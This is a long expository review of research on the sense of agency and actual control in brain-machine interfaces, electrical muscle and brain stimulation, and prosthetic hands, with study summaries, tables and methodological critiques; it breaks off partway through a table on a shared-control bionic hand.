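Novices using EEG have little except the cursor to judge their control by. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues, in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (2022), studied a man who had much more. He could not move his fingers after injuring his spinal cord in a diving accident. He had a 96-electrode implant in his motor cortex and more than 800 hours of experience in the research programme. When the decoder identified a movement, a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles and his own hand moved.

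On each trial, a voice told the participant to open his hand, close it, extend his thumb or bend it. A screen hid his real hand and showed a life-size virtual hand in the same place. On some trials, the researchers secretly made the real hand, the virtual hand or both do the opposite of the cue. He then said whether he had generated the movement. He could not sense the position of his fingers normally, but he had learned to recognise each movement from how the stimulation felt.

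| What gave him information about the movement | "Yes" when it matched the cue | "Yes" when it did the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual hand only | 93.8% | 5.2% |
| His own hand only, felt but not seen | 97.5% | 8.8% |
| Both hands, doing the same thing | 100% | 7.6% |

When the two hands did opposite things, he was much less sure. He said yes on 68.9% of trials when only his own hand matched the cue, and on 52.2% when only the virtual hand did. His answers therefore depended more on what he felt than on what he saw. But the question may have been hard to answer on these trials, because "the movement" could have referred to either hand.

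### Feeling control or feeling success

The man's answers followed the feedback almost perfectly, but they do not show that he could feel control as distinct from success. The researchers defined the feedback relative to the cue and analysed only the trials, about 60% of the total, on which the decoder had identified the cued movement for at least 0.6 seconds. On all of these trials, his hand either obeyed the decoder and did what the cue required, or made the opposite movement and did neither.

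Trials on which the decoder made a mistake could show whether the participant was responding to success or sensing how well the decoder had identified his intention. Suppose he was cued to open his hand and tried to, but the decoder identified "close" and the software opened the hand anyway because it followed the cue. If he felt in control, he would be responding to success. If he didn't, he might be sensing the decoder's error.

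Serino and colleagues also left out a whole session in which the participant reported trouble controlling the system and no sense of agency. This was reasonable because they wanted to study trials on which the system worked, but the session would have been useful evidence about whether his sense of agency tracked his actual control. The study shows that a practised user can detect a wrong movement very reliably. The random trials in Evans and colleagues' study are the better test of whether people can recognise a success they did not cause, and novices mostly could not.

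### What the motor cortex adds

Serino and colleagues also looked for signs of the feeling in the motor cortex. They trained an algorithm to predict the man's yes-or-no answers from the electrical activity around the implant. Its predictions became better than chance about 0.27 seconds after the decoder identified a movement, and reached 0.41 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

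Much of this could have been the brain's response to whether the movement was right or wrong, which also predicted his answers. The researchers therefore took a combined measure of his answers and confidence and removed whatever the feedback could explain. Brain activity still predicted what remained, but it accounted for at most 3% of the variation. This suggests that the motor cortex carries a little information about agency beyond the feedback itself. The recordings can't establish whether it helps produce the feeling of agency, because the implant recorded from nowhere else.

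The motor cortex activity after his hand moved may matter more for people who use these devices. Before the movement, activity there reflected what he was trying to do, but afterwards it more closely resembled the movement the stimulator had made. When the stimulator opened a hand he was trying to close, the decoder's evidence for "close" weakened and its evidence for "open" grew. Seeing the virtual hand make the wrong movement had no such effect.

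Serino and colleagues conclude that bodily feedback improves actual control as well as the feeling of it. That seems right when the device makes the correct movement. But a tightly coupled machine has to estimate what a person wants from signals that the machine itself has changed. When the device makes a wrong movement, the decoder could mistake the sensation of that movement for an intention to make it, and so continue it. The researchers calibrated the decoder while the stimulator was moving the participant's hand, which may have made this confusion more likely.

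*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the trials on which the man's two hands did opposite things. His answers depended partly on a rhythm of about eight cycles per second in his motor cortex. He was more likely to say yes if the rhythm had been at a particular point in its cycle about a quarter of a second before his hand moved. The researchers found a similar relationship in 30 healthy people using an EEG system and 10 others lifting a finger. In these groups, the relationship also involved the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements.

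Bertoni and colleagues suggest that the rhythm helps carry predictions about a movement to the regions that process its result. If so, the feeling depends partly on prediction, as the comparator model claims, and Evans's novices may have had predictions too weak to affect it. The evidence is correlational, because nobody altered the rhythm to see whether the feeling changed.

The rhythm is also a reason to be cautious about using the feeling to measure control. The rhythm predicted the man's answers even among trials with the same kind of feedback, so two trials on which the device responded identically could have felt different because of the state of his brain beforehand.

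### Successes that the machine supplies

Some engineers add false successes on purpose. Stroke patients can use BCIs to practise movements they have lost, but may give up if the system keeps failing to respond. In *Modulating Frustration and Agency Using Fabricated Input for Motor Imagery BCIs*, Hougaard, Knoche and colleagues (2022) tested a remedy called fabricated input, in which the software supplies a success timed to look as though the person caused it.

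Sixteen healthy people imagined grasping with their right hand to squeeze a ball on a screen or make a cartoon kiwi jump. In some rounds, the software guaranteed success on 30% of trials. These successes came at a random moment during the five seconds when people were trying, so that they would seem to be people's own. The overall success rate explained 55% of the variation in how much control people felt. The rate at which the decoder recognised their imagined movements explained 28%. These figures overlap, because recognised movements also produced many of the successes.

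Some participants noticed something odd. One said that the ball sometimes squeezed "before I even started thinking", and another wondered, "did I even do this?" Six of the 16 described the responses as random or uncontrollable. But the participants did not know that the software was supplying successes, and they could easily have attributed the odd behaviour to an unreliable BCI.

In a second experiment, 13 stroke patients played the same games by blinking. An eye-tracker detected the blinks, although the patients wore a headband that appeared to be reading their brain activity. The software accepted blinks on half of the trials and supplied successes on anywhere from none to all of the other trials.

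The maximum amount of fabricated input gave the patients no more control than they had without it, if control is measured as the success rate of a patient who always blinks minus that of one who never blinks. Without fabricated input, those rates would be 50% and 0%, for a control score of 0.50. With the maximum amount, they would be 100% and 50%, for the same score. But the patients felt more in control as successes became more frequent, though the effect was weaker than in the healthy group.

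This trade-off may be worthwhile in rehabilitation. Hougaard and colleagues note that training can help the brain recover even when the decoder is inaccurate, and a less frustrated patient may practise for longer. The trade-off would be worse in a device that people use to act in the world, such as an AI-assisted robotic arm, because users would overestimate how much they controlled it.

Bertoni and colleagues taught 30 healthy participants to close a virtual hand by imagining that they were squeezing their own. In the main experiment, the decoder controlled the hand on only a third of the trials. On the rest, participants began imagining the squeeze when they saw a cue, and the hand closed after a random delay of 3 to 5.5 seconds, regardless of their brain activity.

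On a nine-point scale, people gave an average rating of 5.75 when the hand was pre-programmed and 5.57 when they controlled it, a difference well within chance. When the researchers revealed the pre-programming, all 30 said they had been unaware of it.

The comparison is not quite fair, because people chose when to start in the trials they controlled but followed a cue in the others. The researchers had also told them to spread their ratings around a midpoint of 5, so the ratings don't measure how strong the feeling was overall. Most importantly, people only ever tried to close the hand. If they had tried to keep it open in some of the cued trials, they would quickly have discovered that they couldn't.

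### Whether better control feels better

The evidence so far suggests that people judge their control by results. Better control usually produces better results, so people with more control should still tend to feel more in control. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021), participants imagined moving their right hand to make a robotic hand press a key, then rated how closely its movement followed their will. Those with more accurate decoders did feel more in control, although nobody had told them how accurate their decoders were.

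Decoder accuracy was modestly related to felt control, explaining about 19% of the variation among 27 people in the first experiment and about 9% among 30 new people in the second. Caspar and colleagues take this to suggest that the sense of agency over a BCI may not be illusory. But their result is compatible with that of Evans and colleagues. A better decoder moves the hand at the right moment more often, so people could have learned how much control they had by watching the hand.

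Caspar and colleagues also asked people to estimate the time between the keypress and a tone that followed it. The average estimates were about the same for the robotic hand and for people's own hands. The researchers conclude that people can feel agency without bodily feedback. But they had no condition in which the hand moved passively, as they acknowledge, and their measure, intentional binding, is itself doubtful.

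The kind of brain signal also seems to matter. In *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements controlled through different paradigms* (2019), Nierula, Spanlang and colleagues gave 29 women virtual-reality headsets that showed a virtual body in place of their own. In one condition, the women moved the body's arm towards a button by imagining the movement. In another, they moved it by staring at the button, which flickered at a particular rate, and the decoder detected the same rate in the visual part of the brain. In a third, they only watched the arm move.

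The women reported the strongest sense of agency when they imagined the movement, less when they used the flickering button, and least when they watched. Yet in both BCI conditions the arm moved only if the decoder detected the right signal. Imagining a movement resembles the way people normally act, which may have made the arm's movement feel more like their own.

The experimenters also programmed accidents in which the arm knocked over objects such as a vase and a coffee cup. The women felt more responsible for the damage when they imagined the movement than when they watched. When they used the flickering button, they felt no more responsible than when they watched, even though the arm would not have moved without them.

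### Who controlled each part

In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled the settings and could change them without telling anyone. The other parts of the action varied.

| Device | Goal | Start | Execution | Stopping | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (Evans and colleagues) | Researchers, using an arrow | The program, when the cursor appeared | Decoder, or software alone on random trials | Nobody: the decoder had no "stop" option | In control on 84% of normal trials and 39% of random ones |
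| Stimulated hand (Serino and colleagues) | Researchers, using a spoken cue | The man, once the decoder identified a movement | Muscle stimulator | Perhaps the man, by ceasing to try | "Yes" on 97.5% of trials when his hand matched and 8.8% when it did the opposite |
| Robotic hand (Caspar and colleagues) | Researchers chose the keypress | The participant chose when, with some false starts by the decoder | Pre-recorded finger movement | Nobody once it began | Stronger in people with more accurate decoders |
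| Pre-programmed virtual hand (Bertoni and colleagues) | Researchers | A timer | Animation | Nobody | About the same as when people controlled it |

None of the experiments tested whether people could stop the device. Only the stimulated hand might have allowed this, because its decoder had a resting state. But if the sensation of a wrong movement was changing the signals the decoder relied on, the resting state would have been hardest to use during a wrong movement.

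### Practice and bodily feedback

Most of the participants were beginners. People in Evans's experiments had an average of 80 practice trials, and Hougaard's healthy participants practiced for about five minutes before calibration. More experienced users might be better at telling their own successes from the machine's. When Caspar and colleagues trained people on two consecutive days, felt control did not change. But two days is a short time to learn a new skill, and decoder accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 61.7% (chance is 50%), an improvement people could hardly have noticed.

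The man with the implant distinguished right movements from wrong ones more sharply than Evans's novices did. He had practiced far more and the implant gave a clearer signal, which may both have helped. Bodily feedback cannot explain the difference, since he did almost as well when only the virtual hand gave him useful information.

The choice of trials probably helped too. The researchers kept only those on which the implanted user's decoder had worked, whereas Evans's decoder was wrong almost a quarter of the time even on normal trials. When a novice said no on a normal trial, the cursor may really have been disobeying. With only one implanted user, we can't tell how much each difference contributed, and his 844 analysed trials give us a lot of information about him but little about anyone else.

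Bodily feedback was most useful when the virtual hand was misleading. If a person sees the hand closing on a screen but feels it opening, the sensation gives them a reason to doubt what they see. It would give them no such reason if the machine made the movement they wanted. They would then have to notice that the movement came too early, or when they had not tried to make it, to recognise that the machine had supplied it. This should be easier with a faster and more reliable device, because people would know more precisely when to expect a response.

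An experiment could test whether a practised implant user can distinguish controlling a movement from just seeing the right movement happen. The researchers would give the user one of four movements to make without telling the software which one. On some trials the software would ignore the implant and choose a movement at random, which would match the user's goal about a quarter of the time. A user who can feel the difference should report being in control less often after these chance matches than after movements the implant had commanded.

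## Electrical stimulation that starts a movement or the wish to move

A brain-controlled cursor is supposed to move after a person tries to move it. Electrical stimulation can reverse that order by moving a person's finger before they move it themselves. If the finger moves only slightly early, people often say that they moved it. Surgeons have also made some patients feel a wish to move by applying current directly to the brain.

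### A finger that moves early

Electrical muscle stimulation sends pulses of current through electrodes on the skin. The current excites the nerves that supply a muscle, which contracts whether or not the person is trying to use it. Doctors first used the technique to restore movement after injuries such as the one that paralysed the man in Serino's study. Engineers have since tried it on healthy people, for example to teach drumming or help them catch a falling object. Devices that act on the body range from gentle prompts to forces that people can hardly resist (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026, *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*).

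People whose muscles contract this way usually feel that something else moved them. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, tested whether better timing could change that. Twelve people held a hand over a touchscreen and tapped with the ring finger as soon as a target appeared. On every trial, a single electrical pulse also made the finger tap, at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling. After each tap, people rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

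Without stimulation, participants took an average of 267 milliseconds to tap. The earlier the stimulation made them tap, the less they felt that they had done it.

| Timing of the tap or pulse | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Pulse as the target appeared | 1.25 |
| Tap about 160 ms before the person's usual reaction time | 1.89 |
| Tap up to 80 ms before the person's usual reaction time | 5.13 |
| Pulse about 300 ms after the target, with no gain in speed | 6.81 |

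Kasahara and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the ratings, after converting them to a scale from 0 to 1:

felt agency = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (gain − 77.6)))

The gain is how many milliseconds earlier the tap comes than it would at the person's usual reaction time. The curve gives 0.79 for no gain, 0.65 for 40 milliseconds, 0.49 for 80 and 0.20 for 160. The researchers recommended a gain of 80 milliseconds as the best compromise between speed and agency. For someone who normally reacts in 280 milliseconds, the tap would then come 200 milliseconds after the target appears. The pulse has to be sent at 160 milliseconds, because the finger needs about 40 more to reach the screen.

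A score of 0.49 is about halfway between "I did it" and "I did not do it", so people stopped being sure at roughly 80 milliseconds. The average rating of 5.13 covers every gain from 0 to 80 milliseconds, and individual ratings varied widely around it. Still, some people gave the highest rating to taps the stimulator had made. One participant thought only the strength of the pulses was changing, and noticed no pulse on the trials they rated 7.

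In a second experiment, 12 new people sometimes tried to tap and sometimes relaxed while the same pulse, delivered 160 milliseconds after the target, moved their finger. When they relaxed, their average agency rating was 1.1. When they tried to tap, they felt significantly more agency, but the researchers detected no change in when the finger reached the screen.

Both the comparator model and retrospective inference can explain this, because people who were trying to tap had prepared the movement and also had it in mind.

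### Whether the speed remains

Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time Directly After Removing EMS*, repeated the first experiment with a more precise touch sensor. A gain of 40 milliseconds, half the original figure, kept felt agency above the midpoint for 15 of 18 people. They used that gain in a training study.

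Seventeen of the participants trained on three separate days, with the pulses timed differently each day. After they took the stimulator off, they reacted 8.1 milliseconds faster than before on the day the pulses had given them the 40-millisecond gain. They were 3.9 milliseconds faster on the day the pulses had come at the same moment as the flash they were reacting to, and 0.9 milliseconds slower on the day the pulses had come after their own reactions.

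The researchers conclude that feeling agency during training is the key to keeping some of the extra speed. The evidence for this is rather weak. The 40-millisecond training worked clearly better than training with late pulses, but its advantage over training with very early pulses was not statistically significant. Even a clear advantage might have come from practising at a more natural speed rather than from feeling agency. The team also measured reaction times only right after training, and the 8-millisecond gain may not last until the next day.

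### When people have something to decide

In these experiments people had only one thing to do. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes deliberately removed any choice, because people tend to justify choices after the fact. *Whose Touch is This?* (Tajima and colleagues, 2022) added a choice. Fifteen people saw the words "red" and "blue" on opposite sides of a screen, each printed in the other's colour. They were told to touch, for example, either the word "red" or the word printed in red, using the hand on that side. The task is confusing enough that, without stimulation, people took about half a second to respond and were right 77% of the time.

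The stimulator then moved a finger on either the correct or the incorrect side, 100 to 600 milliseconds after the words appeared. When the person and the stimulator touched different sides, people could easily tell who had answered. They reported high agency if their own touch came first and low agency if the stimulator's did.

When both touched the same side, the feeling of agency faded gradually as the pulses came earlier, as in Kasahara's curve. People also felt more agency when the answer was right, so the stimulator could act about 50 milliseconds earlier before their ratings fell to the midpoint.

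Tajima and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to take credit for success. But they assumed that the person and the stimulator agreed whenever the screen registered touches on only one side. The result appeared as soon as the first touch landed, so someone about to choose the other side could have stopped before touching it. Some of the mistakes counted as shared may therefore have been caused by the stimulator alone, and people would have been right to disown those.

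In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of control. Twelve people had to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. In one condition, the stimulator fired on every trial at a fixed time chosen using Kasahara's method. The stimulator had no information about the light's colour, so this was a hidden-goal test.

People responded correctly on 50.4% of trials, because they could rarely stop the finger from tapping at a red light. With equal numbers of red and green lights, that gives a control score of about 0.01. They noticed their lack of control, rating their agency at red lights 1.5 out of 7 on average. One participant reported trying not to move and moving anyway.

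Their average rating at green lights, just 3.5, is more surprising. The stimulator did what people wanted and made them only about 26 milliseconds faster than in practice, well within the range that had felt acceptable when there was no choice. Perhaps the red lights had taught people that the finger would tap whatever they did, and knowing this weakened their feeling of control even over the taps they wanted. If so, people's feeling of control can depend on what would have happened had they decided differently, provided they have seen it happen.

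### Waiting for a sign of the decision

A stimulator could avoid overriding people if it responded to a sign that they had decided to move. In *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation*, Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann (2024) used the readiness potential as this sign. It is a slow change in the EEG that begins up to two seconds before a voluntary movement.

The participants first tapped a screen whenever they felt the urge, while the system learned to distinguish the second before a movement from a period of rest. Next, they relaxed while a stimulator moved their finger at unpredictable times. Finally, they tapped at will again, and the stimulator fired whenever the system detected a readiness potential. The researchers analysed data from ten people.

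The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of movements it found, averaged 0.7 out of 1. People felt more in control with the system than when the stimulator moved them passively, but less than when they tapped unaided. Intentional binding did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

The ratings are hard to interpret because participants gave only one per condition. When the system missed an intention, they tapped for themselves, and those taps could have raised the rating for the whole condition. The researchers also didn't ask after each pulse whether the person had been about to move, so they could not count false triggers. Several participants thought the pulses rarely matched their intentions. One estimated the overlap at 40% and two others at 15%, while another thought the timing was coincidence.

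Gehrke and colleagues tested whether people feel some control over a stimulator that responds to brain activity. They describe their evidence for a preserved sense of agency as weak. They only suggest that such a system could act before the person does and make them faster. Tanaka and colleagues point out that the study reported no reaction times.

Tanaka's team looked for the sign in the muscle instead. A muscle becomes electrically active some tens of milliseconds before it produces movement. Their device detects this activity and stimulates the same muscle within about 0.3 milliseconds. Stimulation this late can still save time because a stimulated muscle contracts faster than one under voluntary control.

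With this device, people tapped in 175 milliseconds rather than 199 when they had nothing to decide. In the test with red and green lights, they were correct on 89.2% of trials, for a control score of 0.78. Average agency ratings were 5.3 at green lights and 6.1 at red ones. The errors came partly from false triggers, so people did not have complete control, but they had, and felt they had, far more control than with the fixed timer. This control came with a smaller gain in speed, about 23 milliseconds rather than the 80 that Kasahara had hoped for.

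### A wish that comes from an electrode

Muscle stimulation doesn't change people's intentions, so they can tell when it goes against them, but brain stimulation may change the intentions themselves. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, studied seven patients during operations to remove brain tumours. The patients were awake, under local anaesthetic, because surgeons often stimulate the surface of the brain and watch for effects before deciding what they can safely cut. According to *The Psychologist*, three patients received stimulation in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and four in the premotor cortex, which is further forward and helps to prepare movements.

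Stimulating the right parietal cortex made patients want to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left made them want to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although electrodes on their muscles detected no activity. Yong (2009) reports in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* that patients used words such as "desire" and "wanting to" without prompting. One felt a desire to lick his lips and then, under a stronger current, said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

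Premotor stimulation had the opposite effect. Patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied that they had moved. One man bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but told the surgeons he had felt nothing.

The neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried had earlier produced urges to move by stimulating a third region, the supplementary motor area. Yong describes those urges as irrepressible and seeming to go beyond the patient's own will. Desmurget's patients felt no such outside force, so they had less reason to suspect that the wish was not theirs.

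Desmurget and colleagues conclude that conscious intention and the awareness of moving arise from parietal activity before a movement begins. Their results show that stimulating this region can produce both experiences without movement. They are weaker evidence that the experiences normally arise there, because current applied at one point can affect connected regions. The study also had very few patients, all with tumours. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one patient's tumour lay close to the stimulated site and could have caused the surrounding cortex to reorganise.

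*Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions* (Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues, 2020) offers another explanation for the premotor result. The researchers asked patients to keep turning a handle during awake surgery and say whether they were managing it. Premotor stimulation stopped the hand, but on eight of nine trials the patients said they were still managing. When stimulation of the sensory cortex stopped the hand, they always noticed.

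Fornia and colleagues suggest that the premotor cortex compares intended movements with actual ones, and that the current disables this comparison. If so, Desmurget's patients may not have noticed their movements because the electrode had disrupted the region that would have detected them. Or they may have had no intention to compare the movements with. Either way, a machine that drives the brain directly could interfere with a person's ability to notice what the machine is doing.

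### Anticipating a choice and making it

If a machine starts an action that a person was about to take, the person gets what they wanted, only sooner. They are still in control if the machine acts on a decision they have already made and would have acted differently on a different decision. If the action would have happened whatever they decided, the machine has made the choice for them.

| Stimulation | Goal | Start | Execution | Stopping | Feeling |
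|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse at a set time (Kasahara and colleagues, 2019) | Researchers | Timer, when the pulse came first | Stimulator | Nobody, once the pulse came | 5.13 out of 7 for taps up to 80 ms early |
| Pulse to either hand (Tajima and colleagues) | Researchers set the question; the first touch decided the answer | Person or timer | Person or stimulator | Nobody, once a touch landed | With opposing touches, high only if the person's came first |
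| Pulse after brain activity (Gehrke and colleagues) | Researchers | Person or detector | Person or stimulator | Not tested | Between voluntary and passive movement |
| Pulse after muscle activity (Tanaka and colleagues) | Researchers, using a light | Person, with some false triggers | Person and stimulator together | Person, until the muscle became active | 5.3 when tapping, 6.1 when keeping still |
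| Parietal current (Desmurget and colleagues) | The wish came from the electrode | No movement | No movement | Not tested | A wish to move, or a belief in having moved |
| Premotor current (Desmurget and colleagues) | None | Surgeon | Patient's muscles | Not tested | Denial of having moved |

Only Tanaka's muscle-triggered device clearly anticipates a choice. Kasahara's timer made the tap happen whether or not the person still wanted it. Arguably, the timer carried out a choice the participants had made at the start, when they agreed to tap at every target, just as someone who sets an alarm clock controls when it rings, even while asleep. But the participants could not cancel a particular tap, and Tanaka's red lights show what happens when people have a reason to change their minds.

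A machine that predicts a decision before the person has settled on it is harder to classify. Gehrke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people could cancel a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began. The readiness potential can start well before that point. A stimulator triggered by its early part might match people's wishes almost every time, but it would take away their last chance to cancel. A device triggered by muscle activity takes away much less, because that chance has largely passed by then.

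Parietal stimulation raises a different problem, because it could change the decision itself. If a device gave someone a wish to move and then moved their hand, the movement would match the wish and would probably feel like their own. A hidden-goal test, in which the experimenter supplies the goal, would not detect the interference. In Desmurget's experiment, patients wanted to move but did not, so it remains unknown whether people would act on a wish that an electrode had given them or could decide against it as they can with any other passing urge.

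## Prosthetic hands and the feeling that a limb is one's own

About 45% of people with arm amputations use a prosthesis regularly, according to earlier work cited in *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?* (Maimon-Mor and Makin, 2020). The paper lists awkward control, the lack of touch and demanding training among the reasons more people don't. A prosthesis gives its owner no control when it isn't worn, so engineers have looked for ways to get people to keep wearing one.

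A popular idea is that people reject prostheses because the devices don't feel like real body parts. Researchers use *embodiment* to mean experiencing an artificial limb as part of one's own body, and sometimes also to mean that the brain treats the limb as a body part. Musk hopes for something similar with an AI that feels like part of the person. Researchers can use prosthetic hands to check whether a device that feels like part of someone also does what that person wants.

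### The rubber hand illusion

People can come to feel that an object belongs to their body within seconds. In the rubber hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen described in 1998, a participant hides one hand behind a screen and looks at a rubber hand on the table. An experimenter strokes the hidden hand and the rubber hand with brushes at the same time. Most participants come to feel the touch on the rubber hand and that the hand is theirs. According to *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement*, this usually takes 10 to 12 seconds of stroking, and a delay of more than 300 milliseconds between the two brushes breaks the illusion. Turning the rubber hand to an angle that a real hand could not take also breaks it.

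The participant does nothing in this experiment, so it reveals little about agency. Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012) added movement in *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own*. Participants put their right hand in a box with a wooden hand on top, and latex gloves covered both hands. A thin rod connected the two index fingers, so the wooden finger rose and fell with the real one.

In the main comparison, 32 people went through four conditions. In two, they tapped their finger about once a second. In the other two, they relaxed it while the experimenter used the rod, out of sight, to move both fingers together. For each kind of movement, the wooden hand lay in a natural position in one condition and faced the opposite way in the other. After three minutes of each condition, participants rated statements from −3 (totally disagree) to +3 (totally agree). Some concerned ownership, such as "I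 felt as if the rubber hand was my hand", and others agency, such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw".

| Who moved the finger | Position of the wooden hand | Ownership | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Natural | 2.12 | 2.52 |
| Participant | Turned round | −0.62 | 2.20 |
| Experimenter | Natural | 1.57 | −0.61 |
| Experimenter | Turned round | −0.91 | −1.50 |

Participants had complete control of the wooden finger when they tapped, because the rod carried every movement across, and none when the experimenter worked the rod. Their agency ratings followed this difference closely, but their ownership ratings depended mostly on the hand's position. People could therefore control a hand that did not feel like theirs, and feel that a hand was theirs while someone else moved it. *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* later found the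 same separation between agency and ownership.

The two feelings do influence each other a little. Participants felt slightly more agency when the hand lay in a natural position, and slightly more ownership when they moved it themselves. In another experiment, Kalckert and Ehrsson asked people to close their eyes and point to where they felt their hidden finger was. After tapping in time with the wooden finger, they pointed 1.7 centimetres closer to it than before. People who felt more ownership tended to shift further, but the shift was not clearly related to agency.

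These participants could easily judge their agency because they knew whether they were tapping or relaxing. The wooden finger made a movement they wanted only when they made it too. Bertoni's pre-programmed virtual hand, which fooled people by moving as they wanted, was a harder test.

People don't seem to need a feeling of ownership to move well, either. *Weakening the subjective sensation of own hand ownership does not interfere* reports an experiment that weakened people's feeling that their own hand was theirs and found no effect on rapid finger movements. It also describes a patient who, after brain damage, felt that his entire body was not his own but apparently had no trouble planning or making movements.

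### Feeling a missing hand close

Users of motorised prosthetic hands can barely feel the hand move, so they have to watch it. Many amputees prefer older cable-operated hooks, which look nothing like a hand, because they can feel the hook's movement through the cable.

Marasco, Hebert and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory movement perception improves motor control for prosthetic hands*, tried to supply the missing sensation. They worked with six amputees whose surgeons had redirected the nerves of the lost hand into muscles higher up, such as the biceps. When they try to close the missing hand, that muscle contracts, and electrodes on the skin can detect the signal and trigger a prosthesis to close.

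The redirected nerves also carry sensation. Vibrating a muscle about 90 times a second can create the illusion that a joint is moving, and these amputees felt their missing hand, wrist or elbow move. All six reported such movements without prompting. Participants demonstrated the movements with their remaining hand, and the researchers recorded 22 different ones across the group.

Three of the amputees then used their muscle signals to close a virtual hand they could not see. The researchers showed them a picture of a hand 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% closed and asked them to match it. The virtual hand responded only to these signals, so this was a hidden-goal test with four possible goals. As the hand closed, participants received the 90-hertz vibration, a sham 20-hertz vibration, or no vibration.

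With the 90-hertz vibration, all three matched the targets about as well as five able-bodied people did in a similar task. One participant, who had little idea where the hand was without feedback, improved the most. The other two had already done fairly well without it. The sham vibration helped less, which suggests that the improvement came from feeling the hand close and not just from noticing a buzz.

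The sensation also seemed to help people detect interference. In another task, the three participants caught a falling block with the virtual hand in pairs of attempts, and the software secretly delayed their command in one attempt of each pair. They could detect shorter delays when they felt the hand move than when they only saw it, and even shorter delays when they both felt and saw it. With only three participants, Marasco and colleagues could report only consistent trends for this task.

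They also used intentional binding to study agency, and concluded that intention, felt movement and vision together gave participants a sense of agency over the robotic movements. The doubts about binding apply here too, so the matching task, which concerns actual control, is stronger evidence. In an announcement from Cleveland Clinic (2018), Marasco said the technique could "blur the lines" between what patients' brains perceive as self and as machine. But the control shown in the matching task would have been just as useful if participants had felt the movement and still regarded the hand as a tool.

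The illusion can also mislead users, because vibration alone produces it. Participants felt the missing hand close even when no prosthesis was moving. If software vibrated the muscle while the prosthesis stayed open, a user who was looking elsewhere could believe they had closed it. The sensation improves control only when the vibration matches the prosthesis's movement.

### How the brain sees a prosthesis

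If a prosthesis became part of the body, we might expect the brain to treat it as a hand. An earlier study, *Artificial limb representation in amputees*, seemed to support this. When people looked at pictures of prostheses, those who relied more on a prosthesis in daily life showed more activity in visual areas that respond to hands. But those areas partly overlap with areas that respond to tools, so the brain could have been treating the prosthesis as a tool.

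Maimon-Mor and Makin therefore compared patterns of brain activity instead of overall amounts. They scanned 32 people missing a hand, from birth or after amputation, and 24 people with two hands. Everyone looked at pictures of hands, tools, cosmetic prostheses that resemble hands, and "active" prostheses that can grip, such as hooks. The more alike the patterns for two kinds of object, the more similarly the brain represented them.

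In two-handed people, cosmetic prostheses produced patterns close to those for hands, and active ones produced patterns close to those for tools. In the one-handed group, the patterns for the two kinds of prosthesis were more alike, as though prostheses had become their own category. This similarity was greater in people who used a prosthesis more, with use explaining about 18% of the variation. Use had no detectable relationship with how hand-like the patterns were.

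The researchers also showed 26 of the one-handed participants pictures of their own prosthesis. The participants' brains represented it less like a hand than two-handed people's brains represented a similar-looking device. The participants seem to have learned to distinguish their prosthesis from a hand as they became familiar with it.

This is good evidence against the idea that skilled use makes this part of the brain respond to a prosthesis as it does to a hand. It does not settle what happens elsewhere, because the scans measured responses to pictures while nobody was using a prosthesis. The participants also may not have felt that their prostheses were part of them. In the team's earlier work, one-handed people on average neither agreed nor disagreed with statements expressing that feeling.

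### A hand that finds the object by itself

Some newer prostheses carry out part of a movement without a command. Marshall Trout and colleagues at the University of Utah fitted a commercial prosthetic hand with fingertip sensors that let each finger find an object by itself. The published peer review file for *Shared Human-Machine Control of an Intelligent Bionic Hand* (2025) describes how the hand works and what the journal's reviewers thought of it.

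The difficulty with ordinary muscle control is that once a finger touches something, a tiny change in its position causes a large change in force. Trout's system divides the work as follows:

1. Electrodes on the forearm record muscle activity, and a decoder estimates how far the user wants each finger to bend.
2. If a fingertip comes near an object, a small neural network estimates the distance from the sensor readings.
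3. The machine moves that finger until it touches the object with almost no force, and holds the contact position.
4. The user's muscle signals then move the finger around that position. Trying to close the hand further squeezes the object.

When the user squeezes, the combined command is roughly:

finger position = c + (1 − c) × f(u)

Here c is the contact position, on a scale from 0 (open) to 1 (closed), and u is the user's effort to close the finger, from 0 to 1. The function f is a curve that rises slowly at first, which makes light forces easier to produce. If the finger meets a small object at 0.75, the user's whole range of effort covers the last quarter of the movement, which makes control four times finer even without the curve. If the hand averaged the user's and the machine's commands instead, the user could not close the finger beyond 0.9 while the machine held it at 0.8.

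The team compared this system with muscle signals alone. Six people with intact arms tried to move an object over a barrier without squeezing hard enough to "break" it. Six held a ball for as long as they could. Four people with amputations below the elbow tried to hold a fragile object with less than 15 newtons of force. During each task, participants also responded to a vibration, because people respond more slowly when they have more on their mind.

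| Task | Measure | Muscle signals alone | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a fragile object (six intact people) | Success rate | 59% | 89% |
| | Peak force | 9.7 newtons | 7.6 newtons |
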